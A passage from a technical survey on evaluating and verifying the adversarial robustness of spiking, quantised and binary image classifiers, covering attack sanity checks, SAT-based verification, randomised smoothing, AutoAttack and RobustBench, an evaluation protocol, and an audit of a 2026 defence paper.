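2. Run all of them through the network, and record the values that reach the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, giving the original image and the inner points one label and the edge points the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as those of the original network.
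5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this modified network, starting from the original image.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

Every edge point is now an adversarial image, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The last step measures how hard the problem was by comparing the attack with random search. If the attack succeeds on 95% of images and random search on 90%, the test was too easy to reveal much about the attack.

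Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, all with per-pixel budgets, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks, which passed the test. An evaluation that fails the test can't support a claim of robustness, but the failure doesn't prove that the defence is useless.

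The test suits networks of step functions because it changes only the last layer. The attack still has to work through all the spikes or rounded activations, using the same surrogate as in the real evaluation. The rescaling matters especially for binary networks. Without it, the new layer might produce small scores, which would remove the saturation that makes ordinary PGD fail and let a weak attack pass the test.

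The test needs little adaptation for spiking networks whose last layer only adds up its inputs over time. The total score depends only on how many times each neuron in the previous layer fired, so the evaluator can train the new layer on those spike counts. With Poisson coding, the counts vary between runs, so the evaluator would also have to check the planted images on fresh random draws.

This test seems to have no published results on spiking networks yet, and its rule for skipping images could cause problems there. If small changes to an image leave the spike counts unchanged, the last layer receives identical inputs for the inner and edge points, and no new layer can separate them. The test would then skip the images in the flattest regions, where a surrogate is most likely to fail. An evaluator should report the share of skipped images next to the test score, since a perfect score on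 the easiest half of the images would be weak evidence about the rest.

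## Can robustness be proved for these networks instead of tested?

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, even if it passes every check, while a proof gives a lower bound. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a perturbation budget, and tries to prove that no change to the image within that budget alters the predicted label. Verified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof.

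Suppose a network classifies 80% of test images correctly, 45% are still classified correctly under the best attack, and a verifier proves robustness for 30%. True robust accuracy then lies between 30% and 45%. For the 15% of images in between, the attack failed but the verifier found no proof, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on them. A better attack could lower the 45% and a better verifier could raise the 30%, without any change to the network. Both figures must refer to the same network, images and perturbation budget. If they do, and an attack succeeds on an image that has a proof, one of the two programs has a bug.

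An exact verifier, given enough time, returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial image. Faster, incomplete verifiers only estimate what each layer can output, so they may return "unknown" even when the network is robust.

### Why step functions help a verifier

A binary neuron has no useful gradient, but it has only two possible outputs, so a logical formula can describe it exactly. A SAT solver is a program that checks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies such a formula.

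A solver cannot feasibly try every image. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which gives as many as $17^{3072}$ images. Instead, when a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver records the few choices responsible and rules out every other assignment that contains them.

Whole numbers also avoid rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that exact verifiers for ordinary networks ignore floating-point rounding. An attacker can exploit this to fool a network that has passed verification. Sums of +1 and −1 are exact, so the solver and the binary network compute the same result.

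### One binary neuron as a counting rule

Take a neuron with $n$ inputs of ±1, weights of ±1 and a bias $b$. If $k$ of the inputs have the same sign as their weights, the weighted sum is $k - (n-k) + b$. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

$$k \ge \frac{n-b}{2}.$$

With five inputs and a bias of −0.5, the right side is 2.75, so at least three inputs must match their weights. Let $l_i$ be true (counted as 1) if input $i$ matches its weight, let $D$ be the right side rounded up, and let $y$ be true if the neuron outputs +1. Then

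$$y \iff l_1 + l_2 + \dots + l_n \ge D .$$

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used this rule to translate a whole network into a logical formula. Rounding up doesn't change the neuron's output, because the count is a whole number. The threshold $D$ also accounts for batch normalisation, a rescaling step between the weighted sum and the sign function. In one of their examples, a neuron with weights +1 and −1, a fractional bias and four rescaling constants reduces to outputting +1 if the first input is +1 or the second is −1.

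Ordinary SAT solvers can't add, so the formula has to keep a running count. Let $r_{i,j}$ mean that at least $j$ of the first $i$ inputs match. Then

$$r_{i,j} \iff r_{i-1,j} \;\lor\; \big(l_i \land r_{i-1,j-1}\big),$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The last entry, $r_{n,D}$, is the neuron's output. The full formula joins the rules for all the neurons and adds two conditions: every pixel stays within the budget, and the predicted label is wrong. Any solution is an adversarial image, and a proof that no solution exists is a proof of robustness for that image.

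### How large a binary network can a solver handle?

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with 500 hidden neurons, which needed formulas averaging about 5 million clauses. The table shows their best method's results on 200 correctly classified digits with photographic backgrounds, with a limit of five minutes per image.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Adversarial image found | Undecided |
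|---|---|---|---|
| 1 brightness step | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 steps | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 112 | 84 |

At three steps, the network is therefore robust on between 21 and 102 of the 200 images.

Jia and Rinard reduced the computation by changing both the solver and the network. Their solver works with the counting rule directly and keeps a tally for each neuron. If a neuron has to output +1 and $n-D$ of its inputs already fail to match, the solver infers that all the others must match. Their training method sets most weights to zero and penalises large thresholds, because small counts are easier for the solver to handle. For adversarially trained networks, they also round the input pixels to a grid with spacing 2ε, so an attacker can normally choose between only two levels per pixel.

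For one network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the penalty on thresholds cut the mean solving time from more than 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds, while clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell much further, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

The next table gives results for their larger layout, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The solver reached a definite result for every test image, so verified accuracy equals true robust accuracy.

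| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 0.11 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 0.12 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 0.18 s |

Judging by its layer sizes, the CIFAR-10 version has about 62,000 binary neurons. An exact verifier for a full-precision network of the same layout took 422 seconds per image at 8/255 and timed out on 5.4% of images. The binary network is easy to verify, but its low accuracy limits the result. Its verified accuracy at 2/255 was 30.5%, far below the 45.9% of a smaller full-precision network.

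Other solvers accept different kinds of binary network. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) handles networks that are only partly binary. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) also verifies a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

A solver can have bugs too, so Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built one that writes out each proof for a separate, formally verified program to check. Their benchmark has 960 problems, and in 125 of them no adversarial input exists. The solver proved this for all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. The solver was also about twice as fast as Jia and Rinard's, which produces no checkable proofs. While developing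 the checker, they found a bug in their own solver that was hard to find by ordinary testing.

Their method can also estimate how many adversarial inputs exist, which helps distinguish a network with one rare failure from one with millions. It produced checked estimates for 827 of the 960 problems. With the settings they used, each estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

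### How many adversarial images does PGD miss?

Exact answers make it possible to measure an attack's errors directly. Jia and Rinard did this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for networks trained with different surrogates for the sign function. The "hard tanh" surrogate is a rectangle, and the tanh surrogate is a smooth bump. The adaptive version adjusts the bump's width at the start of each training epoch to make PGD as strong as possible. For the last row, the training data also included images that the verifier found after PGD had failed. Each attack used the same surrogate that its target network was trained with.

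| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Share of breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 48% |
| Tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 43% |
| Adaptive tanh | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 31% |
| Adaptive tanh, with images from the verifier | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 31% |

PGD with the training surrogate made the first network look twice as robust as it was. It also ranked the second network slightly above the third, although the third is over 5 percentage points more robust. The four networks differ, so the table doesn't isolate the surrogate's effect on the attack. On one smaller network, switching only PGD's surrogate from hard tanh to tanh raised its success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%.

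These results are strong evidence that reusing the training surrogate can be misleading. Jia and Rinard ran PGD with one surrogate at a time, so the results don't show how much an ensemble of surrogates would miss. These networks would be a good test of the 19-attack ensemble, since the correct answers are already available.

### A proof for the unrounded network may not carry over

Verifiers for ordinary networks are more advanced, so an engineer might verify a network first and round it afterwards. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows why this isn't safe. Rounding 5/16 to one, two and three binary places gives 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. A later neuron that needs at least 0.3 to respond would respond to 1/2 and 3/8 but not to 1/4. A network can therefore lose its robustness when the precision increases and regain it when the precision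 increases again.

They compared a full-precision network with its quantised versions on 244 handwritten digits, allowing changes of one or two brightness steps. On 25.0% of the digits, the full-precision network was robust and the 6-bit version was not. The figure was 2.9% at 8 bits and 0.4% at 10 bits. Most of the 6-bit gap seems to come from ordinary mistakes, because that version misclassified 26.6% of the digits without any attack. Even so, a proof that the full-precision network was robust on those digits would not have held for the quantised network that runs on the chip.

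Giacobbe and colleagues also compared exact answers with an iterated version of FGSM. At 7 bits the attack missed four non-robust digits, which they describe as 10% of the non-robust total. Their accuracy figures imply that this total includes digits the network misclassified even without an attack. Of the roughly 13 non-robust digits that it otherwise classified correctly, the four misses would be about 30%. At 10 bits the attack missed none. The numbers are very small, but they fit the pattern in Jia and Rinard's results.

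### Verifying the rounded network directly

Giacobbe and colleagues encoded the chip's exact whole-number arithmetic for a solver that reasons about strings of bits. For a network with 890 neurons, the median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, they proved robustness for 99% of the tested images at 6 bits, but every attempt at 7 bits and above timed out.

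Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, give a theoretical reason for the difficulty. Verifying an idealised ReLU network is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check but finding one may take exponential time. Verifying a quantised network can be PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still. But the proof uses very wide numbers and conditions on individual output bits, which ordinary robustness checks don't need. With a fixed number of bits, running the network once is enough to check a proposed adversarial image, so the search for one stays in NP.

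They sped up the solver by first calculating the range of values each neuron can take within the budget. If a neuron's input is always negative, for example, its output is always zero and the solver can skip it. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters, this and two smaller changes cut the median solving time from 2,798 seconds to 5. The method decided all 99 images when each pixel could change by one brightness step, but only 54 of 97 when it could change by four.

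Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, turned the problem into linear inequalities over whole numbers and decided all 97. Their tool was about 100 times faster on the images both methods could decide. But depth remained a problem. On a network with two hidden layers, success fell from 100% at one brightness step to 24.5% at four, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

A later tool verifies much larger quantised networks, but against a different threat, an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) verified networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons. These networks round only their weights and biases, so the tool avoids the rounded activations that make the other proofs so slow.

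### Bounds for spiking networks

A spiking network is harder to encode because each neuron carries its membrane potential from one time step to the next. Özdenizci and Legenstein's VGG-11 has 286,720 neurons and runs for eight steps, so an exact formula would need about 2.3 million variables for the spikes and more for the potentials.

Bound propagation avoids the search by tracking ranges of values. Take a neuron with a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.9 and an input between 0.38 and 0.50 at every step. Its potential lies between 0.38 and 0.50 at the first step, 0.72 and 0.95 at the second, and 1.03 and 1.36 at the third. The neuron must first fire at the third step, so no change within the input range affects these three outputs.

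If the input lies between 0.35 and 0.45, the potential at step three is between 0.95 and 1.22, and the neuron may or may not fire. Its potential resets to zero if it fires and stays just below 1 if it doesn't. A simple interval must include both values and everything in between, so the next spike is uncertain too. For a constant input, the neuron would fire exactly once in steps three and four, but the interval doesn't capture how firing at step four depends on what happened at step three. Bounds can therefore become too loose to prove anything after several steps and layers.

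Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, adapted two bounding methods to spiking neurons and used them in training. S-IBP propagates intervals, while S-CROWN bounds each neuron with linear functions, which can preserve some of the connections that intervals lose. The researchers report that the training reduced attack error by up to 37.7%, with a 3.7% loss in original accuracy. Attack error is measured by testing, so the reduction doesn't show how many images have a proof of robustness.

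Other research verifies the behaviour of spiking networks instead of their image classification. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024) verifies controllers for physical machines. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that checked whether small circuits fire in the expected patterns, and names the explosion in the number of states as a common limitation. For example, ten neurons with ten possible potentials each have ten billion joint states.

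### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, needs only the network's answers, so spikes and rounding cause it no difficulty. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the correct label with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. The vote then keeps that label for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

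$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so no classifier can treat the two sets very differently.

With σ = 0.25 and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, this radius covers changes of only about 1.5/255 per value. The evaluator also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of runs. Even if all 100,000 runs gave the correct label, the evaluator could be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 0.95. Covering changes of 8/255 per value would require a radius of 1.74.

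The guarantee covers only the vote, so the original network may still be easy to fool on a single clean image. An evaluator therefore can't combine a proved accuracy for the vote with an attacked accuracy for the original network to get a lower and an upper bound. Taking 100,000 votes would also cancel the energy savings that make spiking networks attractive.

Poisson coding, also known as rate coding, already adds randomness to the input, and Mukhoty and colleagues (2024) used this to derive certificates for rate-coded spiking networks. A simple argument shows how such a certificate can work. Encode an image and its altered version with the same random numbers. At each time step, a pixel's spike differs between them with a probability equal to the change in that pixel's value. Over $T$ steps, the probability that any spike differs is at most

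$$T \sum_i |x_i - x'_i| ,$$

so the probability of the correct label can't fall by more than this. If that probability is 0.9 and the network runs for four steps, the correct label keeps its majority as long as all the pixel changes add up to less than 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps over the whole image. A budget of 8/255 per value allows 24,576 steps on a CIFAR-10 image. A sharper argument could improve on this simple bound, but it would have to improve it almost a thousandfold to cover that budget.

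## What should a credible robustness evaluation contain?

Robustness proofs cover only small networks or tiny perturbations, so most claims about spiking and quantised networks still rest on tests with attacks. Researchers have published standards for such tests since 2019, but mainly for networks with ordinary gradients, and the standards need some changes to suit networks of step functions.

### The published standards

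In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in which every item would have exposed a flaw in some real evaluation. They regard a few omissions as serious enough to invalidate a claim, including a vague threat model, no attack designed for the particular defence, and no released code or trained network. They also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to confirm that the success rate doesn't rise, and trying at least one attack that needs no gradient and one that uses only the predicted label.

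If a defence contains non-differentiable layers, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to attack an otherwise undefended network with the same layers. If that attack fails, the layers are obstructing it. They also warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

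Defence papers soon followed the main advice. The share that tested an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to the new defence.

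Tramèr and colleagues recommend a process rather than a fixed set of tests. The evaluator reads the paper and code, forms a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail, and tries the simplest attack that would get around the problem. Two of their cases closely resemble networks of step functions.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a line leading away from an image and found plateaus separated by jumps, so the gradient at any point reflected only the plateau around it. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, using noise about as large as the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacking with this averaged gradient reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to zero for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

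The second, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among one full-precision network and two networks with 2-bit activations. Its original evaluation already used a BPDA-style gradient, which left accuracy at 13.5% with a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD instead of 40. This reduced accuracy to 1.5%, even with a smaller budget of 0.031.

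Ordinary settings can matter just as much. Another of the thirteen defences combined several networks trained to disagree with one another, and its paper claimed 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. The table shows the defence's accuracy as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps | 48% |
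| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack added, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. The attack would therefore have passed the doubling test at 10% accuracy, even though every image had an adversarial version within the budget.

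### What AutoAttack assumes about gradients

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the amount of tuning that each new defence required, and built AutoAttack so that the evaluator has nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
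- APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The first three take 100 steps per run. For a correctly classified image whose three highest scores are $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$, the basic form of the DLR loss is

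$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Scores of 40, 30 and 0 give the same loss, −0.25, as scores of 4, 3 and 0, so the large output scores of a binary network can't saturate it. But the first three attacks all need a gradient that passes through the step functions inside the network, and this loss doesn't provide one.

AutoAttack can still run on a spiking network, using whatever surrogate gradient the network's code supplies, normally the one from training. The surrogate is then a hidden setting in an attack with no visible ones, and three of AutoAttack's four component attacks share it. The fourth, Square Attack, appears to be weaker on spiking networks than on ordinary ones. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

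Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, based a public ranking on AutoAttack. They excluded three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random outputs, and those that run an optimisation loop on each input. Such designs often make attacks fail without adding much robustness. They considered BPDA suitable for testing the first kind but thought it could hardly be standardised. They said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test appeared. A spiking network falls under the first exclusion because its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. If it uses Poisson coding, it also falls under the second because its outputs are random.

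RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any outside attack has produced. For the top CIFAR-10 model in 2021, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 66.58%, and the best known attack reduced it to 66.56%. On some spiking networks, by contrast, changing only the surrogate has changed robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. The standard test works well on the networks it was designed for, but those results don't show that it works on the networks it excludes.

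RobustBench was still the most widely used standard benchmark in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), and it still relied on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* adds non-robust networks for comparison, to show how much clean accuracy each defence loses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how new defences keep failing against adaptive attacks. Adversarial training has remained effective in tests, but it lowers clean accuracy, needs a lot of computation for large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of change to the input.

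### A protocol for networks of step functions

The following protocol combines these standards with the results on spiking, quantised and binary networks.

1. State the threat model and the valid inputs, because nobody can refute a claim without them. Include the budget, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker may submit fractional pixel values or events. A white-box attacker may use any surrogate, not only the one from training.
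2. Keep the real step functions in the forward pass, because an image that fools a smoothed copy may not fool the network.
3. Tune the surrogate's sharpness, because a width that suits one network can make the attack stall on another. Scale the widths to the spread of membrane potentials in each layer.
4. Vary the surrogate's shape, because different shapes break different images. Include an attack based on firing rates and one that fits the width to each neuron, such as ASSG.
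5. Run each attack until doubling the steps changes nothing, with several restarts and at least two losses, because any single search can get stuck. One of the losses should be unaffected by the size of the scores.
6. Add Square Attack, a label-only attack and images made on similar networks, because these don't depend on the surrogate under test. For a converted network, include images made on the ordinary network it came from.
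7. Test the attack itself on an undefended network with the same neurons and on planted adversarial images, because failure on a known weakness exposes a weak attack.
8. Save the images and score them again on the deployed network, with its real rounding, hardware and fresh random draws, because a search can exploit errors in a simulation or a lucky draw.
9. Count an image as broken if any valid attack breaks it, because a real attacker can choose the best method for each image. Report clean accuracy, uncertainty, computation, all settings and code, so that others can check the result.

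If a black-box attack in step 6 breaks many images that the white-box attacks missed, or if the attack fails the test in step 7, the evaluator should go back to step 3. Only reporting the lower robust accuracy would leave the faulty attack unfixed.

Releasing code saves other researchers a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from the 2018 conference as attacking them. Releasing the trained network also helps, because a retrained copy may differ from the one in the paper.

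For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

A credible evaluation should report the standard error of the measured accuracy, which at 20% accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 test images and 0.4 for 10,000. This error reflects only the choice of test images, not the possibility that a stronger attack would lower the accuracy. Claims about a training method also require testing several trained networks, since two runs of the same method can differ.

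### Auditing a claim from 2026

In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, Wang and colleagues build a defence on their argument about neurons near the threshold. It is called Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO) and has two parts. The first is a penalty during training for every membrane potential within a distance $\delta$ of the threshold:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - |V - V_{th}|\big).$$

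The weight on this penalty starts near zero and rises during training. The second part adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to each neuron's potential, which makes firing probabilistic. This noise is large relative to the threshold of 1. A neuron whose potential is 0.5 below the threshold would still fire about 21% of the time.

The theory behind TGO does not certify robustness. One of its bounds assumes that the network is continuously differentiable, which a spiking network is not. Another treats the network as linear within each pattern of spikes and leaves out the jumps between patterns, through which a small change to the image alters the output.

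The main tests used FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random start, and PGD with 7 to 40 steps, all with a perturbation size of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a spiking wide ResNet with SNN-RAT's regularised adversarial training kept 14.18% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adding TGO raised this to 33.13% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.44% to 87.33%. With TGO but no adversarial training, accuracy was 51.40% under FGSM but only 0.45% under 40-step PGD.

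Wang and colleagues ran two stronger attacks on CIFAR-100: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and multi-targeted PGD, which tries several wrong classes. For TGO, they averaged the gradient over three random draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent for wide ResNets with adversarial training. The "sparse gradients" rows add the penalty Liu and colleagues proposed.

| Attack | Defence | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
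|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-targeted PGD | Adversarial training only | 10.01 | 7.56 | 5.66 | 3.92 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | With sparse gradients | 16.88 | 13.67 | 9.52 | 7.33 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | With TGO | 21.23 | 16.35 | 10.58 | 7.40 |
| APGD | Adversarial training only | 9.34 | 6.85 | 4.34 | 3.62 |
| APGD | With sparse gradients | 14.48 | 12.78 | 8.83 | 7.20 |
| APGD | With TGO | 18.93 | 14.32 | 9.71 | 7.53 |

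TGO's lead over sparse gradients shrinks from 4.35 points at 7 steps to 0.07 at 40 under multi-targeted PGD, and from 4.45 to 0.33 under APGD. Both final leads are within sampling error on 10,000 test images. Going from 20 to 40 steps still cut TGO's accuracy under multi-targeted PGD by almost a third, so the attacks hadn't converged. If the lead kept shrinking with more steps, TGO would fall behind.

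On a smaller network, a VGG-11, TGO fell behind when the attack ran longer. With adversarial training on CIFAR-100, TGO had 12.83% accuracy after 7 steps of PGD, compared with 8.30% for adversarial training alone, but after 40 steps it had 6.59% compared with 7.52%. The accuracy of the network without TGO also rose from 8.30% to 9.62% when the attack went from 7 steps to 10, which is either a misprint or a sign that something was wrong with the attack.

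Measured against the protocol, the evaluation looks like this:

| Step | What the paper reports | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | White-box, 8/255 per pixel value; no limit on attempts stated for a random network | Partly |
| 2. Exact forward pass | Attacks on the spiking network, with no smoothed copy mentioned | Apparently |
| 3. Surrogate sharpness | Attack surrogate not stated | No |
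| 4. Surrogate shape | No comparison of surrogates | No |
| 5. Convergence | Several algorithms, but accuracy still falling at 40 steps | Partly |
| 6. Gradient-free and transfer attacks | None | No |
| 7. Test of the attack | Undefended networks fell to 0.02% or less; no planted images | Partly |
| 8. Scoring on the deployed network | No re-test on fresh draws or hardware | No |
| 9. Reporting | Clean accuracy and averages of three runs, without their spread; code promised on acceptance | Partly |

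The missing surrogate is the most important gap, and an obvious one to try is the surrogate that matches the noise in TGO's neurons. By Gygax and Zenke's result for a single noisy neuron, this is a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.63, and Wang and colleagues derive the same curve. An attacker could use it directly, average over many more than three draws, and compare the result with ASSG.

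Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of TGO, a penalty and added noise, on a VGG-11 with regularised adversarial training. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 6.9% with neither part, 6.2% with the penalty alone, 9.1% with the noise alone and 9.3% with both. Almost all the gain came from the noise, which can make a network more stable but also makes the attacker's gradient less reliable. The same attack cut accuracy to 0.1% on a noisy network without adversarial training, so the noise alone didn't stop it, which favours stability as the explanation for the gain.

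The results show that the CIFAR-100 wide ResNet with TGO and adversarial training has a robust accuracy of at most about 7.4%, and that it withstood these particular attacks better than the network with adversarial training alone, even at 40 steps. They don't establish that TGO is more robust than the sparse-gradient defence. The evidence for the much larger gain on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from PGD with an unspecified surrogate, so that gain could shrink a great deal under a better attack.

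Schmolli and colleagues had already run several of the missing tests a year earlier. They reported results for all 19 surrogate attacks separately, ran APGD with two losses, and added Square Attack. On one of their networks, increasing PGD from 7 to 40 steps lowered accuracy only from 28.9% to 25.4%, and less than one percentage point of that drop came after step 20. Their evaluation also had gaps. On their main converted network, accuracy under Square Attack fell from 46.5% with 1,000 queries to 36.3% with 5,000, and would probably have fallen further with more.

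### Is the protocol too expensive?

An evaluation that runs 19 surrogates with two losses, five restarts and 100 steps needs 19,000 steps per image. At the speed of the basic attack in the ASSG experiments, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes on one GPU. The actual time would be shorter, because an image needs no further attacks once one succeeds. Averaging over ten random draws would multiply the time by about ten.

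Anyone who can train such a network adversarially has enough computing power for that. Schmolli and colleagues needed about 24.5 hours, on a different processor, to produce one sparse spiking network. Larger datasets and longer simulations would take more computation. An evaluator with little computing power may have to use fewer images, which widens the uncertainty by a known amount. Cutting back the attack instead would add an error of unknown size.

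### Should there be one fixed attack?

Without a fixed attack, two papers can follow the same protocol and still report numbers that are hard to compare. The 19-attack ensemble is the closest thing to a standard for spiking networks, and requiring it as a baseline would be reasonable. But it predates ASSG, and designers could learn to build networks that resist only those 19 surrogates. RobustBench offers a good compromise by listing both the accuracy under a fixed attack, for comparison, and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

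Choosing a surrogate on the test images, unlike training on them, does not invalidate the upper bound on a deterministic network's robust accuracy, because each adversarial image is a real failure however the attacker found it. But a comparison is unfair if the evaluator tunes the attack carefully on one network and hardly at all on its rival. Tuning on separate images, with the same effort for every network, avoids this. If the network is random, picking the most successful of many runs can overstate the attack's success, and retesting with fresh random draws corrects for that.

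A harder objection is that no finite checklist can be enough. Carlini and colleagues say this of their own, and Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. An evaluation should therefore report, for example, that "the listed attacks left 20% accuracy" rather than that "the network is 20% robust", because another attack may lower that figure.

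### Can software design the adaptive attack?

Some of the work is easy to automate. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, which automatically builds an ensemble from the attacks in AutoAttack. The same approach could choose among surrogate shapes and widths for a spiking network. But it can only combine what its designers put into the search, so it wouldn't reveal that a network needs a new kind of surrogate.

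Tramèr and colleagues went further and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For example, one defence with a claimed accuracy of 57% computed a sigmoid, took its logarithm, and later took another logarithm to obtain the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They found this by reading the code. Accuracy fell below 5% after they removed the unstable operations, changed the loss and added restarts, changes that an automated search over step sizes would not have found.

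But that argument dates from 2020 and applies to programs that adjust existing attacks. A language model that can read a defence's code, write a new attack and run it isn't limited in the same way. The evaluator could easily confirm its successes from the saved images, but would still need the planted images and the other checks if it failed.
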